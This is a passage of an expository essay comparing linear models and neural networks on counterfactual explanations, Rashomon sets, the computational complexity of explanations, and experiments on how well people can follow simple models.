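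| Flagged if the score is above | Words to remove | Irreducible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 15,504 |
| 10 | 10 | 184,756 |
| 5 | 15 | 15,504 |
| 0 | 20 | 1 |

A decision based on twenty inputs can have at most 184,756 irreducible removal sets, whatever the model. No irreducible set can contain another, because the larger one would then be reducible. Sperner's theorem, proved in 1928, states that the largest collection of sets with this property consists of all the sets that contain half of the items, which for twenty inputs means all the sets of ten. A linear model with equal weights reaches this maximum, so having many such explanations can't make neural networks different in kind from older models.

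Having many inputs doesn't guarantee many explanations either. Suppose one word contributes 20 to the score, nineteen others contribute 0.1 each, and the threshold is 10. Removing the first word lowers the score from 21.9 to 1.9, while removing all the others only lowers it to 20. The decision therefore has just one irreducible explanation, which contains only the first word. The number of explanations depends on how evenly the evidence is spread and how far the score is from the threshold.

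Many explanations can also be nearly the same. The first three explanations that Martens and Provost list for one of the web pages have six words each, and five of those words appear in all three.

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) extended the method to inputs of any type by setting an input to a reference value, such as its average, instead of removing a word. They trained a logistic regression with twelve inputs on 70% of 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, then simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 23%. One rejected applicant had six irreducible explanations and another had fifteen.

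These counts depend heavily on how we describe the inputs. The upper and lower ends of an applicant's credit-score range are separate inputs to the model, but they move together. For the applicant with fifteen explanations, resetting both ends is enough to reverse the decision, and twelve of the fifteen include at least one of them. If we treat the range as a single input, those twelve become one, and the total falls from fifteen to four. The other applicant's total falls from six to five, which is now the larger of the two.

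The explanations depend on the reference values too. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also tried replacing each input with the value they would expect from the applicant's other inputs, based on applicants the system would approve. With those values, the only explanation for each of these two applicants was that their income was too low.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Average values as the reference | 6 | 15 |
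| The same, with the credit-score range as one input | 5 | 4 |
| Expected values as the reference | 1 | 1 |

Some of the explanations describe applications that nobody could make. All the loans have the same interest rate and length, so the monthly instalment is practically a fixed multiple of the loan amount. Yet the first applicant's shortest explanation reduces the loan amount and leaves the instalment unchanged. The explanation is correct about how the model would respond, but the applicant can't make that change. Explanations of a network trained on the same inputs would have the same problem.

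### Which sets of explanations a linear model can have

The linear model with twenty equal words can have 15,504 explanations, but we can describe them all in one sentence: remove any five of the words. We can describe the explanations of any linear model in a similar way. Let the *excess* be the score minus the threshold. Removing a set of inputs reverses the decision if their contributions add up to at least the excess. The contributions and the excess therefore determine every explanation.

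This rules out some combinations of explanations. Suppose a classifier detects loan advertisements, and a page contains the words "loan", "credit", "offer" and "apply". If the model is linear, and removing "loan" and "credit" reverses the decision, and so does removing "offer" and "apply", then removing at least one other pair must reverse it too. The contributions of each of these two pairs must add up to at least the excess, so all four add up to at least twice the excess. If we instead pair "loan" with "offer" and "credit" with "apply", at least one of the new pairs must also reach the excess.

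A network with two hidden units avoids this. If each input is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, we can use

h₁ = max(0, 1 − loan − credit)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − offer − apply)

score = 0.5 − h₁ − h₂

The score is positive as long as the page has at least one word about borrowing and at least one about selling. Removing both words of either type makes it negative, while removing one of each leaves it positive. The decision therefore has exactly two irreducible explanations, and no linear model on the same four inputs can have this pair.

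This is a difference in kind, and it comes from interactions. Like a linear model, a generalised additive model can't produce the combination, because replacing an input with its reference value changes the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the other inputs. Decision trees and other models with interactions can produce it.

With twenty inputs, there are 184,756 possible sets of ten inputs. Any selection of these sets could be the complete list of a decision's explanations, so there are at least 2¹⁸⁴⁷⁵⁶ possible lists. A classical bound on linear decision rules limits linear models to at most 2⁴⁰⁰ of these lists, but a large enough network can produce any of them. A trained network may still have a very simple list. Its parameters determine its explanations, as a linear model's do, but we may have to work through the hidden units to find them instead of adding up one number per input.

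Interactions also let an input affect a decision in ways its attribution doesn't reflect. In a linear model, every input in an irreducible explanation must have favoured the decision, because if removing an input didn't lower the score, removing the rest of the set would have been enough to change the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a nonlinear rule with three inputs whose Shapley values for the decision are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Changing any one of the three reverses the decision. The third input's value is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel when averaged over the orders in which the inputs can be added.

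They found something similar in a system that chooses which households should receive a charity's letters. The system multiplies the predicted probability of a donation by the predicted amount, and both predictions come from collections of decision trees. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative attribution in the model that predicts the amount, but it appeared in all six explanations of the decision to send a letter. This is weaker evidence than the constructed example because the attribution concerns only one of the two models and the decision depends on both.

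### Changing inputs by degrees

When inputs can take any value, even a linear model has infinitely many counterfactuals. The linear diabetes model, with weights of 0.8 for sugar and −0.5 for exercise, gives the patient a score of 0.1. We could bring the score to zero by lowering sugar by 0.125 steps, by raising exercise by 0.2 steps, or by any combination of the two that lowers the score by 0.1.

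The points on one side of a linear model's boundary form a half-space, which means that everything on that side of a flat surface gets the same decision. For someone on the other side, there is exactly one nearest point in ordinary Euclidean distance. If the score is s and we need to bring it to zero, the required change in input j is

−s × wⱼ / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

For the diabetes patient, this means lowering sugar by 0.090 steps and raising exercise by 0.056. If we shift the patient's values slightly, the nearest point shifts by at most the same amount.

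A unique counterfactual explanation can still be long. In the diffuse model with 10,000 equally large weights, the smallest change that reverses a score of 1 is the adversarial one, which changes every input by 0.01. This explains the decision correctly, but it lists 10,000 changes, more than anyone would want to read.

Other measures of distance can give different answers. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people the closest situation in which an automated decision would have been different. They measured distance by dividing each input's change by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the results. For a linear model without limits on the inputs, this usually selects a single input, the one that raises the score most for a change of typical size. If two inputs tie, infinitely many answers are equally close. Ramon, Martens and colleagues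 (2020) left Wachter's algorithm out of *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* because it can't deal with many yes-or-no inputs, which are common in such data.

In a network, the points that would get a different decision can form separate regions. Suppose a network flags patients whose temperature is too far from normal, and its score is max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1, where x is the number of degrees above normal. The network doesn't flag a patient with a normal temperature, and its decision changes at one degree above normal and one degree below. If the patient's temperature is slightly above normal, the smallest change that would alter the decision is a rise, and if it is slightly below, the smallest is a fall. So two unflagged patients with almost the same temperature can get opposite explanations, which can't happen in a linear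 model.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Three hidden units can compute a bump for one input that equals 1 when the input is average and falls to 0 one step above or below. If the score is 0.5 minus the sum of the bumps, it is positive only for people who are far from average on every input, in either direction. With 20 inputs and 60 hidden units, the score is positive in 2²⁰ separate regions, about a million, all equally far from the average person.

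As with the impossibility theorems, this is a difference in kind from linear models but isn't specific to networks. The score in the last example is a sum of one curve per input, so a generalised additive model could produce it too. We can also describe all million regions briefly by saying that every input has to be far from its average, but a network with interactions between inputs may have regions that we can't describe one input at a time.

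DiCE, a method that Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published in 2020, searches for several counterfactuals at once and favors ones that differ from each other, so that a person can choose the change that suits them best.

Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu studied such choices in linear classifiers in 2019. They use *recourse* to mean a person's ability to change a decision by changing inputs they control. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) reproduces an example in which an applicant could get credit in any of three ways: going from five credit cards to three, reducing their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

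A person may have no recourse even though a linear model always has counterfactuals mathematically. Suppose an applicant's score is 3 points too low and the inputs they can change would add at most 2. The remaining point would have to come from something they can't change, such as their age. In a linear model, we can check for this by adding up the largest gain from each input the person can change, provided they can change the inputs independently. In a network with interactions, the gain from one change may depend on the others, so this sum may not be enough.

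### Whether having many explanations is a defect

Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that the number of explanations may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which some critics consider a disadvantage of the method. They reply that we can rank the explanations by how relevant they are to a particular person, or show only the best one.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a high-dimensional example using data on 587,745 American Facebook users. A logistic regression predicts whether a person is over 50 from which of 10,822 pages they had "liked". An imaginary firm sends an advertisement to the 1% of users with the highest predicted probabilities, which in this sample means anyone above 41.1%. It would have sent one to a 34-year-old with 64 likes, whose predicted probability was 42%. The paper lists five explanations for this decision, each a single like: Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley,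 Neil Young, Leonard Cohen and the website Brain Pickings. If any one of these likes had been absent, the user would not have received the advertisement.

These explanations are short partly because the user was so close to the threshold. In a sample of 500 targeted users, those with more likes had longer explanations, but the explanations were still fairly short compared with the number of likes.

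The program usually looks for the shortest explanation first, but short explanations can contain pages that few people have heard of. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues set the program to favor popular pages, the explanation for one user changed from two obscure pages to four well-known ones, including Pink Floyd and *American Idol*. Both explanations are correct, and the longer one is probably easier to understand.

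They also compared their method with SHAP. For the 34-year-old, they ran SHAP five times, and only Paul McCartney was among the three most important pages every time. Getting a stable top three took eight times as many samples. But they used SHAP to explain the yes-or-no decision, which isn't a linear function of the inputs. The exact contributions to the logistic regression's score take only one multiplication per page to compute, so this comparison makes attributions look less practical for linear models than they are.

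A better argument for counterfactual explanations is that Shapley values can't distinguish a rule that requires one change from one that requires two. Suppose the second loan applicant can change only the loan amount and their income. Changing either is enough to get the loan, but if the lender lowers the maximum acceptable probability of default by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant has to change both. The Shapley values for the decision are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases. In a linear model, though, the excess and each feature's contribution to the score would also show the difference.

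Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan raised a different objection in 2020. If a decision has many correct explanations, somebody has to choose which ones to disclose, and this gives the decision-maker a lot of power. In the example with twenty equal words and a threshold of 15, any given word is absent from 11,628 of the 15,504 explanations. If the inputs came from a loan application and one of them was embarrassing for the bank, the bank could easily give the applicant a true explanation that didn't mention it.

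Ranking explanations by relevance doesn't remove this problem, because somebody has to define relevance. Barocas and his colleagues point out that methods often compare changes to different inputs based on how the inputs vary in the training data. But this variation doesn't show whether a particular person would find it easier to close two credit cards or to pay off $2,250. They also question the assumptions that a recommended change corresponds to something a person can do and that it won't affect other parts of the person's life.

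The objection applies equally to linear models and networks, but it is easier to remedy for a linear model. The bank could publish all the contributions and the excess, and anyone could work out whether a particular input appears in some explanation. A list of thousands of small contributions would be too long for most applicants to read, but an auditor could search it with a computer.

### Explanations from equally good models

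One decision can also have many explanations because many models can fit the data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman made this point in 2001 with an ordinary linear regression. If we have 30 possible inputs and want to use five, there are 142,506 possible sets. Breiman said that many of them usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Each set gives a different account of which inputs matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The term "Rashomon set" comes from the name of this effect.

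With more inputs than training examples, different linear models can even fit the data perfectly. Suppose there are three inputs and two training patients. Patient A has values 1, 0 and 1, patient B has values 0, 1 and 1, and the correct score for both is 1. For any number t, the weights

w₁ = 1 − t, w₂ = 1 − t, w₃ = t

give exactly the right scores. If t is 0, patient A's score comes entirely from the first input. If t is 1, it comes entirely from the third. Suppose a positive decision requires a score above 0.5. The only irreducible explanation is then the first input in one model and the third in the other, although the models make identical predictions for both training patients. They can disagree about new patients, since someone with a value of 1 on every input would get a score of 2 − t.

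With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 training examples, there are at least 9,000 independent directions in which we can change the weights without changing any training prediction. In the example with two patients, a very small ridge penalty selects t = 2/3, because this minimises the sum of the squared weights. Patient A's only irreducible explanation is then the third input. But this unique answer comes from the penalty, and other values of t fit the data equally well.

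This raises the question of whether an explanation would still be true if the developer had chosen another equally good model, though it doesn't make any particular model opaque. The question matters a great deal for recourse, because a bank may replace its model while an applicant is still following advice based on the old one. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on such problems, reports that counterfactuals from one model in a Rashomon set often fail in others. The models may differ because of something as arbitrary as the random seed used in training.

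Suppose a lender's data include salary and total income, which always rise and fall together. One model gives salary a weight of 1 and ignores total income, and another does the opposite. An applicant is 1 point short of approval under both. The smallest change that secures approval under the first model is to raise salary by 1, but this doesn't affect the second model's score unless total income also rises. Raising both by 1 secures approval under either model and any mixture of the two, but it increases the Euclidean distance from the original application from 1 to √2, or about 1.41.

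Pawelczyk and colleagues studied this trade-off more generally. They distinguish recommendations that only minimise the change from those that must also resemble real data, as raising both kinds of income does. They prove that, given a perfect model of how the data arise, the second type requires less than twice as much change as the first. In their experiments, recommendations that resembled real data were also more likely to still work after the model changed. They also derive a limit on the change needed to satisfy two models at once. It depends on how much the models differ on the people they reject, which can be a lot even when their overall accuracy is the same.

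Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for recommendations that work for a whole Rashomon set. For ridge regression, the set is exactly an ellipsoid around the best weights. It is narrow in directions where a change in the weights would noticeably worsen the fit and wide in directions where the data say little. For logistic regression, an ellipsoid is only an approximation. Their method then looks for the smallest change that satisfies

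score under the best model − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ threshold

where x is the applicant's new set of values, ε is how much worse than the best a model may be, and H is a matrix that measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights change. The square root is the largest amount by which any model in the ellipsoid could lower the applicant's score. If the condition holds, every model in the ellipsoid will approve the application.

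For linear models, Turbal and colleagues prove that there is only one nearest recommendation that works for every model in the ellipsoid, and that a small change in the applicant's values moves it by no more than the size of that change. Covering more models requires a larger change from the applicant. They apply the same method to networks by keeping the earlier layers fixed and treating the last layer as a linear model of the learned features. The recommendation still works for every model in the ellipsoid, but they can no longer guarantee that it is unique or stable, because the learned features are a nonlinear function of the inputs.

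In tests on networks, they counted a recommendation as robust only if it worked for every model in a test group. On a credit dataset, all of their recommendations still worked after they retrained the network with different random seeds, compared with 83% for a rival method called T:Rex. When they perturbed the network's weights, all of their recommendations still worked and none of T:Rex's did. However, their recommendations required an average change of 5.06 in that test, compared with 2.77 for T:Rex.

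The results after retraining are encouraging because the formal guarantee covers only networks with the same earlier layers. Two networks can fit the data equally well but learn different features, so that their last layers have different inputs. Linear models fitted to the same data may have different weights, but each weight still applies to the same input.

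## How hard explanations are to compute for each kind of model

If a decision has twenty inputs, a computer can find all its irreducible explanations by trying each of the million or so sets of inputs. With a thousand inputs, there are far more sets than atoms in the observable universe, so the computer needs a faster method. For some questions, such a method always exists for a linear model but may not exist for a neural network.

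Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use this contrast to define interpretability. On their definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if that question is computationally easier to answer about its models. They compare perceptrons, decision trees and multilayer networks whose hidden units use max(0, z), all with yes-or-no inputs. They assume that the computer has every parameter of the model, so their results are more relevant to opacity than the theorems of Günther and colleagues, which concern people who see only an explanation.

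### The questions and the results

Barceló and colleagues ask three main questions about a decision:

- What is the smallest number of inputs we would have to change to reverse it?
- What is its smallest *sufficient reason*, meaning a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are?
- If we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest (called completions) give a positive output?

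To compare the answers, we need a few terms from complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A computer can solve a problem in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to require an enormous search. The hardest problems in NP are called *NP-complete*. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. *coNP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which we can check a counterexample, which shows that the answer is no, in polynomial time.

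For problems at the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, even checking a proposed solution can require a large search. For example, to confirm that a set of inputs is a sufficient reason, we have to check that no setting of the other inputs would change the decision. *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, and its hardest problems are probably harder still. In the table, "complete" means among the hardest in the class.

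| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Whether a given set is a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Polynomial | NP-complete | Second-level complete |
| Number of positive completions | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

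### Why sorting works for a linear model

Suppose a perceptron labels a message as spam if its score is zero or more. The constant is −6, and there are five inputs:

| Input | Weight | This message | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "prize" | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Sender is in the address book | −6 | No | 6 |
| Contains a link | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Is written in capitals | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Uses the recipient's name | −2 | Yes | −2 |

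The score is −6 + 7 + 5 + 4 − 2 = 8. Each input's reference value is the opposite of its actual value, so an input's contribution is how much the score would fall if we changed that input.

We can reverse the decision with the fewest changes by working down the list, as in Martens and Provost's procedure. Deleting "prize" lowers the score to 1, and adding the sender to the address book lowers it to −5, so two changes are enough.

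To find the smallest sufficient reason, we first give every input the value that is worst for the spam label, which makes the score −14. We then restore the real values, starting with the largest contribution. Restoring "prize" raises the score to −7, the unknown sender raises it to −1, and the link raises it to 4. These three facts guarantee that the message counts as spam. No two facts would be enough, because the two with the largest contributions leave the score at −1.

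Barceló and colleagues prove that these procedures always find a smallest answer. The procedures work because changing one input doesn't affect another's contribution. Both mainly involve sorting, so a computer can easily run them on a million inputs.

### How a network can encode a logical formula

A hidden unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which makes it a logical "not". A unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, which makes it an "and". We can build "or" from these, since "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)". Barceló and colleagues use such units to convert any logical formula into a network in polynomial time. A fast way to answer a question about every network would therefore give us a fast way to answer the corresponding question about every formula.

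Their proof for the smallest change uses a problem called vertex cover. Suppose a museum wants to place guards at the junctions between its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. Deciding whether a given number of guards is enough is NP-complete. A network can represent the problem with one input per junction, which is 1 if there is a guard there, and one hidden unit per corridor:

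h = max(0, 1 − u − v)

where u and v are the inputs for the junctions at its two ends. The unit outputs 1 if the corridor is unguarded and 0 otherwise. If the score is 0.5 minus the sum of the hidden units, it is positive only when every corridor has a guard. It starts out negative when there are no guards, so the smallest change that reverses the decision is also the smallest set of guards.

Four corridors that form a square show why sorting no longer works. With no guards, the score is −3.5. A guard at any corner covers two corridors and raises the score to −1.5, so all four inputs look equally useful. A second guard at a neighbouring corner covers only one more corridor, for a score of −0.5, but one at the opposite corner covers the other two and reverses the decision. Sorting the inputs by their individual effects misses this interaction. The square is easy to solve by hand, but nobody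 has found a method that is fast for every large museum.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder because it involves one search inside another. There are exponentially many sets of inputs to consider, and for each one, we have to search for a completion that changes the decision. Even if we could instantly check whether a set was sufficient, we might have to check exponentially many sets. Instant checks would be enough to find an *irreducible* sufficient reason, because we could go through the inputs one at a time and remove each one if the rest remained sufficient. But this might not be the smallest sufficient reason, and the result can depend on the order in which we go through the inputs.

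### Counting and approximating

Counting is difficult for linear models too. If we know only that the message contains "prize" and comes from an unknown sender, there are eight ways to fill in the other three inputs. Seven of them give a score of zero or more. The eighth, a message that uses the recipient's name and has neither a link nor capitals, scores −1.

Sorting doesn't help us count for a large perceptron, because the count depends on which of the many combinations of weights reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues show that finding this count is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, which is #P-complete. So by their definition, perceptrons are not more interpretable than networks for this question.

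However, they find two differences. If the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, a computer can count a perceptron's completions by keeping a table of how many combinations produce each running total. With 1,000 inputs and weights of up to 1,000, the table needs about a billion entries, which is manageable. Counting remains #P-complete for networks with such weights, because the units that encode logical formulas need only small weights.

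The models also differ in how hard the count is to approximate. For a perceptron, a deterministic algorithm can approximate it to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. For networks, no polynomial-time method can do this unless fast randomised methods can solve every problem in NP, which few researchers expect. Such an approximation has to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one. For a network that encodes a formula, this would tell us whether the formula has a solution.

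This second difference matters less when we need only a rough proportion, as we often do. If we try 10,000 random completions, we can estimate the proportion of positive ones to within about one percentage point for any model. But random trials could easily miss a positive output that occurs once in a billion completions, which might be the case a safety inspector is looking for.

We could also relax the definition of a sufficient reason to include any set of inputs that preserves the decision for, say, 95% of the ways to fill in the remaining inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding such probabilistic reasons is still hard for neural networks and for collections of decision trees.

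### Shapley values

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when inputs are independent, calculating a model's Shapley values is as hard as calculating its average output. The average output is easy to calculate for linear regression, because it equals the output for the average input. It is also easy to calculate for decision trees and for models that add up the outputs of many trees.

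Computing an exact explanation from average predictions is #P-hard for logistic regression if the explanation is of the probability, even when every input is an independent coin flip. The average probability generally differs from the probability at the average score. For example, if the score is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%, but the average score of 2 gives a probability of 88%. With n yes-or-no inputs, computing an exact average may require considering 2ⁿ combinations.

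This difficulty depends on what we explain. If we explain a logistic regression's score instead of its probability, each feature's Shapley value is its contribution to that score. Random sampling can estimate the average probability well for both logistic regression and neural networks.

Van den Broeck and colleagues show that correlated inputs can make Shapley values hard to calculate for any class of models that includes a very simple one. In one of their proofs, the model just outputs one of its inputs, but its Shapley values are still hard to calculate when the inputs follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which they depend on each other only through a single shared variable. Shapley values are also hard to calculate when the training data are used as the input distribution.

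These results concern conditional Shapley values. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that marginal Shapley values for linear regression can be computed in polynomial time, even when the inputs follow a hidden Markov model (a sequence of readings driven by a hidden state). In the conditional results, the difficulty comes from dependence between the inputs, not from the model's size or hidden units.

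### Questions about the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extended the comparison from single decisions to whole models in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A *global* sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the output in every case. Every model has exactly one irreducible set of this kind, made up of the inputs that can change at least one decision.

A linear model's weights don't always show which inputs can affect its decision. If the score is 10a + b − 5 and both inputs are 0 or 1, b has a nonzero weight but never affects whether the score is positive. In a model with thousands of inputs, b would matter only if some combination of the others brought the score close enough to zero. Checking whether a given set of inputs always determines the model's decision is coNP-complete for both perceptrons and multilayer networks, so the complexity gap between them disappears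 for this problem. For decision trees, the check takes only polynomial time.

Some questions about a single decision are also hard for linear models in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues show that it is coNP-complete to decide whether an input is missing from every irreducible sufficient reason for a perceptron's decision. Such an input is also missing from every irreducible counterfactual explanation. An auditor checking whether a bank could have mentioned a particular input in such an explanation may therefore face a hard search, even with a complete list of each input's contribution. For networks, the same question is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

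For linear models, though, both of these difficulties depend on weights with many digits. If the auditor rounds the contributions to a few digits, a table of running totals quickly gives the answer for the rounded model. Rounding doesn't help in general with neural networks, because a network with very small weights can still encode a hard logical problem.

### Where the hardness begins

Combining just two linear models can be enough to make explanations hard to compute. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that when two linear models vote on the output, finding the smallest change to the input that alters the output is NP-complete. With five linear models, finding the smallest sufficient reason reaches the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

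Two linear models that are easy to analyse separately can be hard to analyse when combined. Suppose there are five yes-or-no inputs, and each determines whether one of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 38 and 47 is included in a sum. One linear model votes yes if the sum is at least 85, another votes yes if it is at most 85, and a positive decision requires both votes. The sum must then be exactly 85, and the only solution is 38 and 47, although 14, 23 and 47 come close at 84. With hundreds of long numbers, finding a solution is an NP-complete problem called subset sum. The combined model is in effect a tiny neural network, with the two linear models as hidden units that output yes or no.

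An ensemble with a fixed number of decision trees is easier to explain, since finding the smallest input change that alters its prediction still takes polynomial time. Explaining an ensemble of neural networks is in the same complexity class as explaining one network, because a computer can quickly merge the ensemble into a single network.

A neural additive model is a generalised additive model in which a small network computes each input's curve, so it has hidden units but no interactions between inputs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that earlier work had shown how to find the smallest sufficient reason for such a model using a number of verification queries that grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Each query asks a program to prove that an output stays the same over a range of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues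 prove that if the small networks can each take a group of inputs, the problem is again at the second level, even when no group exceeds a fixed size. This suggests that interactions, and not hidden units as such, make the smallest sufficient reason so hard to find.

They also identify conditions that make the problem manageable again. One is having few interactions and little overlap between the groups. Another is requiring a stronger guarantee, under which each small network can take its own worst-case value for a shared input. Suppose two small networks share an input and output −2 and 3 when it is off, and 3 and −2 when it is on. The total is 1 in both cases, so the decision is safe. The stronger test adds each network's worst output, −2 and −2, and rejects the explanation because the total is −4. It can therefore require more inputs than necessary, but it lets us analyse each small network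 separately. In tests on nine benchmarks, their methods found considerably smaller explanations than standard algorithms, for models that were much more accurate than ordinary additive networks.

Barceló and colleagues also studied how depth affects difficulty. Under the usual complexity classes, networks with only a few layers are as hard as deeper ones, so they used a finer measure that treats the size of the change as a separate, small quantity. They show that the smallest change is easier to find in networks with 6 layers than in networks with 36, given an unproved assumption about this measure and a limit on the number of digits in the weights.

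In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham applied complexity theory to circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that is responsible for some of its behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automating this search with provable guarantees. In a linear model, the only parts to search through are the weighted inputs.

### Hard for a computer and hard for a person

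The results on the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason are the clearest formal case for a difference in kind. Sorting answers both questions for a linear model of any size, so adding inputs can never give it the difficulty that networks have, assuming P ≠ NP. But other models with interactions, such as a vote of two linear models, can also have this difficulty. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a single decision tree.

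These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every network, but a network trained on real data may be much easier to explain than one that encodes a museum's corridors. Programs often solve large NP-complete problems in practice, and Refaeli and colleagues report rapid advances in software that verifies networks. The assumption of yes-or-no inputs is probably less of a limitation, since Bassan and colleagues say their results on ensembles extend to inputs with many possible values.

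A more serious limitation is that the definition doesn't measure human understanding, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that it does. It ranks perceptrons above decision trees for one question and below them for another. If the test is how hard it is to compute exact Shapley values with independent inputs, a sum of a thousand trees is easier to explain than the probability from a logistic regression, though most people would call the regression more readable.

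The diffuse linear model with 10,000 inputs and a score of 1 shows that explanations can be easy to compute but long. If a positive decision requires a score above zero, a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason contains 5,001 inputs. The smallest change that reverses the decision is just as easy to compute and shorter, but it still involves 50 inputs, picked arbitrarily from the 5,050 that favoured the decision.

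## Experiments on what people can follow

Nobody can keep 5,001 inputs in mind, and in experiments people lose track of linear models far smaller than that. Most of these experiments measure simulatability by asking people to predict a model's output.

### Two inputs or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one part of New York with help from a linear regression. In the main design, some used a version with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others used one with eight. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the model's prediction. All versions made the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference between the groups came from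 how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, about 1,000 people practised on ten apartments and then predicted the model's output for new ones. People who saw the two weights did best. The reported test statistics imply that their average error was roughly 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other three groups. People who saw all eight weights did worst, roughly 0.3 standard deviations behind those who saw no weights. A second experiment, with lower prices and 750 new participants, gave nearly the same results.

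Anyone who could see the eight weights could have calculated the exact answer with a calculator, but most people evidently didn't, and the extra numbers seem to have hindered them. Adding six inputs was enough to remove the advantage of seeing a linear model's weights, which supports Søgaard's claim that size alone can make a model hard to follow, at least for untrained people.

Seeing the model's weights also made people worse at noticing its mistakes. The model set far too high a price on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added to the price for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who didn't. The difference vanished in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. In the fourth, it returned among people who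 got no warning but essentially disappeared among those told that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the displayed weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

Weights can still help people find a model's mistakes. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms. They had more time and training than the participants, and they were looking for a flaw.

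### Stepping through a calculation

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared decision trees, logistic regressions and very small neural networks, trained on artificial data with two, three or five inputs. They recruited 1,000 people online, gave each person one model of each type, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried.

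For the logistic regression and the network, people filled in a worksheet one multiplication at a time. They then had to say what the model would output if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. People who guessed would have been right half the time on either question.

| Share of people who answered correctly | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
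|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the output | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| "What if" question | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

The difference between logistic regression and the network on the first question could easily be due to chance. On the "what if" question, the difference was statistically significant, and people did no better on the network than by guessing.

The second question may have separated the two models because the effect of changing an input is harder to trace through the network. Working out an output takes the same kind of arithmetic in both, only more of it in the network. But changing one input to a linear model changes only one product, and the score moves by the same amount. In one of the networks, lowering an input from −85 to −89 raised one hidden unit from 206.54 to 216.22 and another from 16.42 to 17.26. The three units in the next layer were already off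 and stayed off, so the score stayed at −4.78. To answer correctly for the right reason, a person had to see that the changes in the first layer couldn't switch on any unit in the second.

Slack and colleagues also counted the arithmetic and logical operations needed to run each model. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. The networks all needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so we can't tell whether people found the networks harder because they were networks or because the calculations were longer. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations. They had planned to include models with ten inputs but dropped them when a pilot study took too long.

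A limit of 100 operations would rule out any linear model with more than about 50 inputs, since each input needs a multiplication and an addition. On this measure, the two garment classifiers in *Dive into Deep Learning* differ only in degree. The linear one uses 7,840 multiplications to classify one picture, and the network with 256 hidden units uses 203,264.

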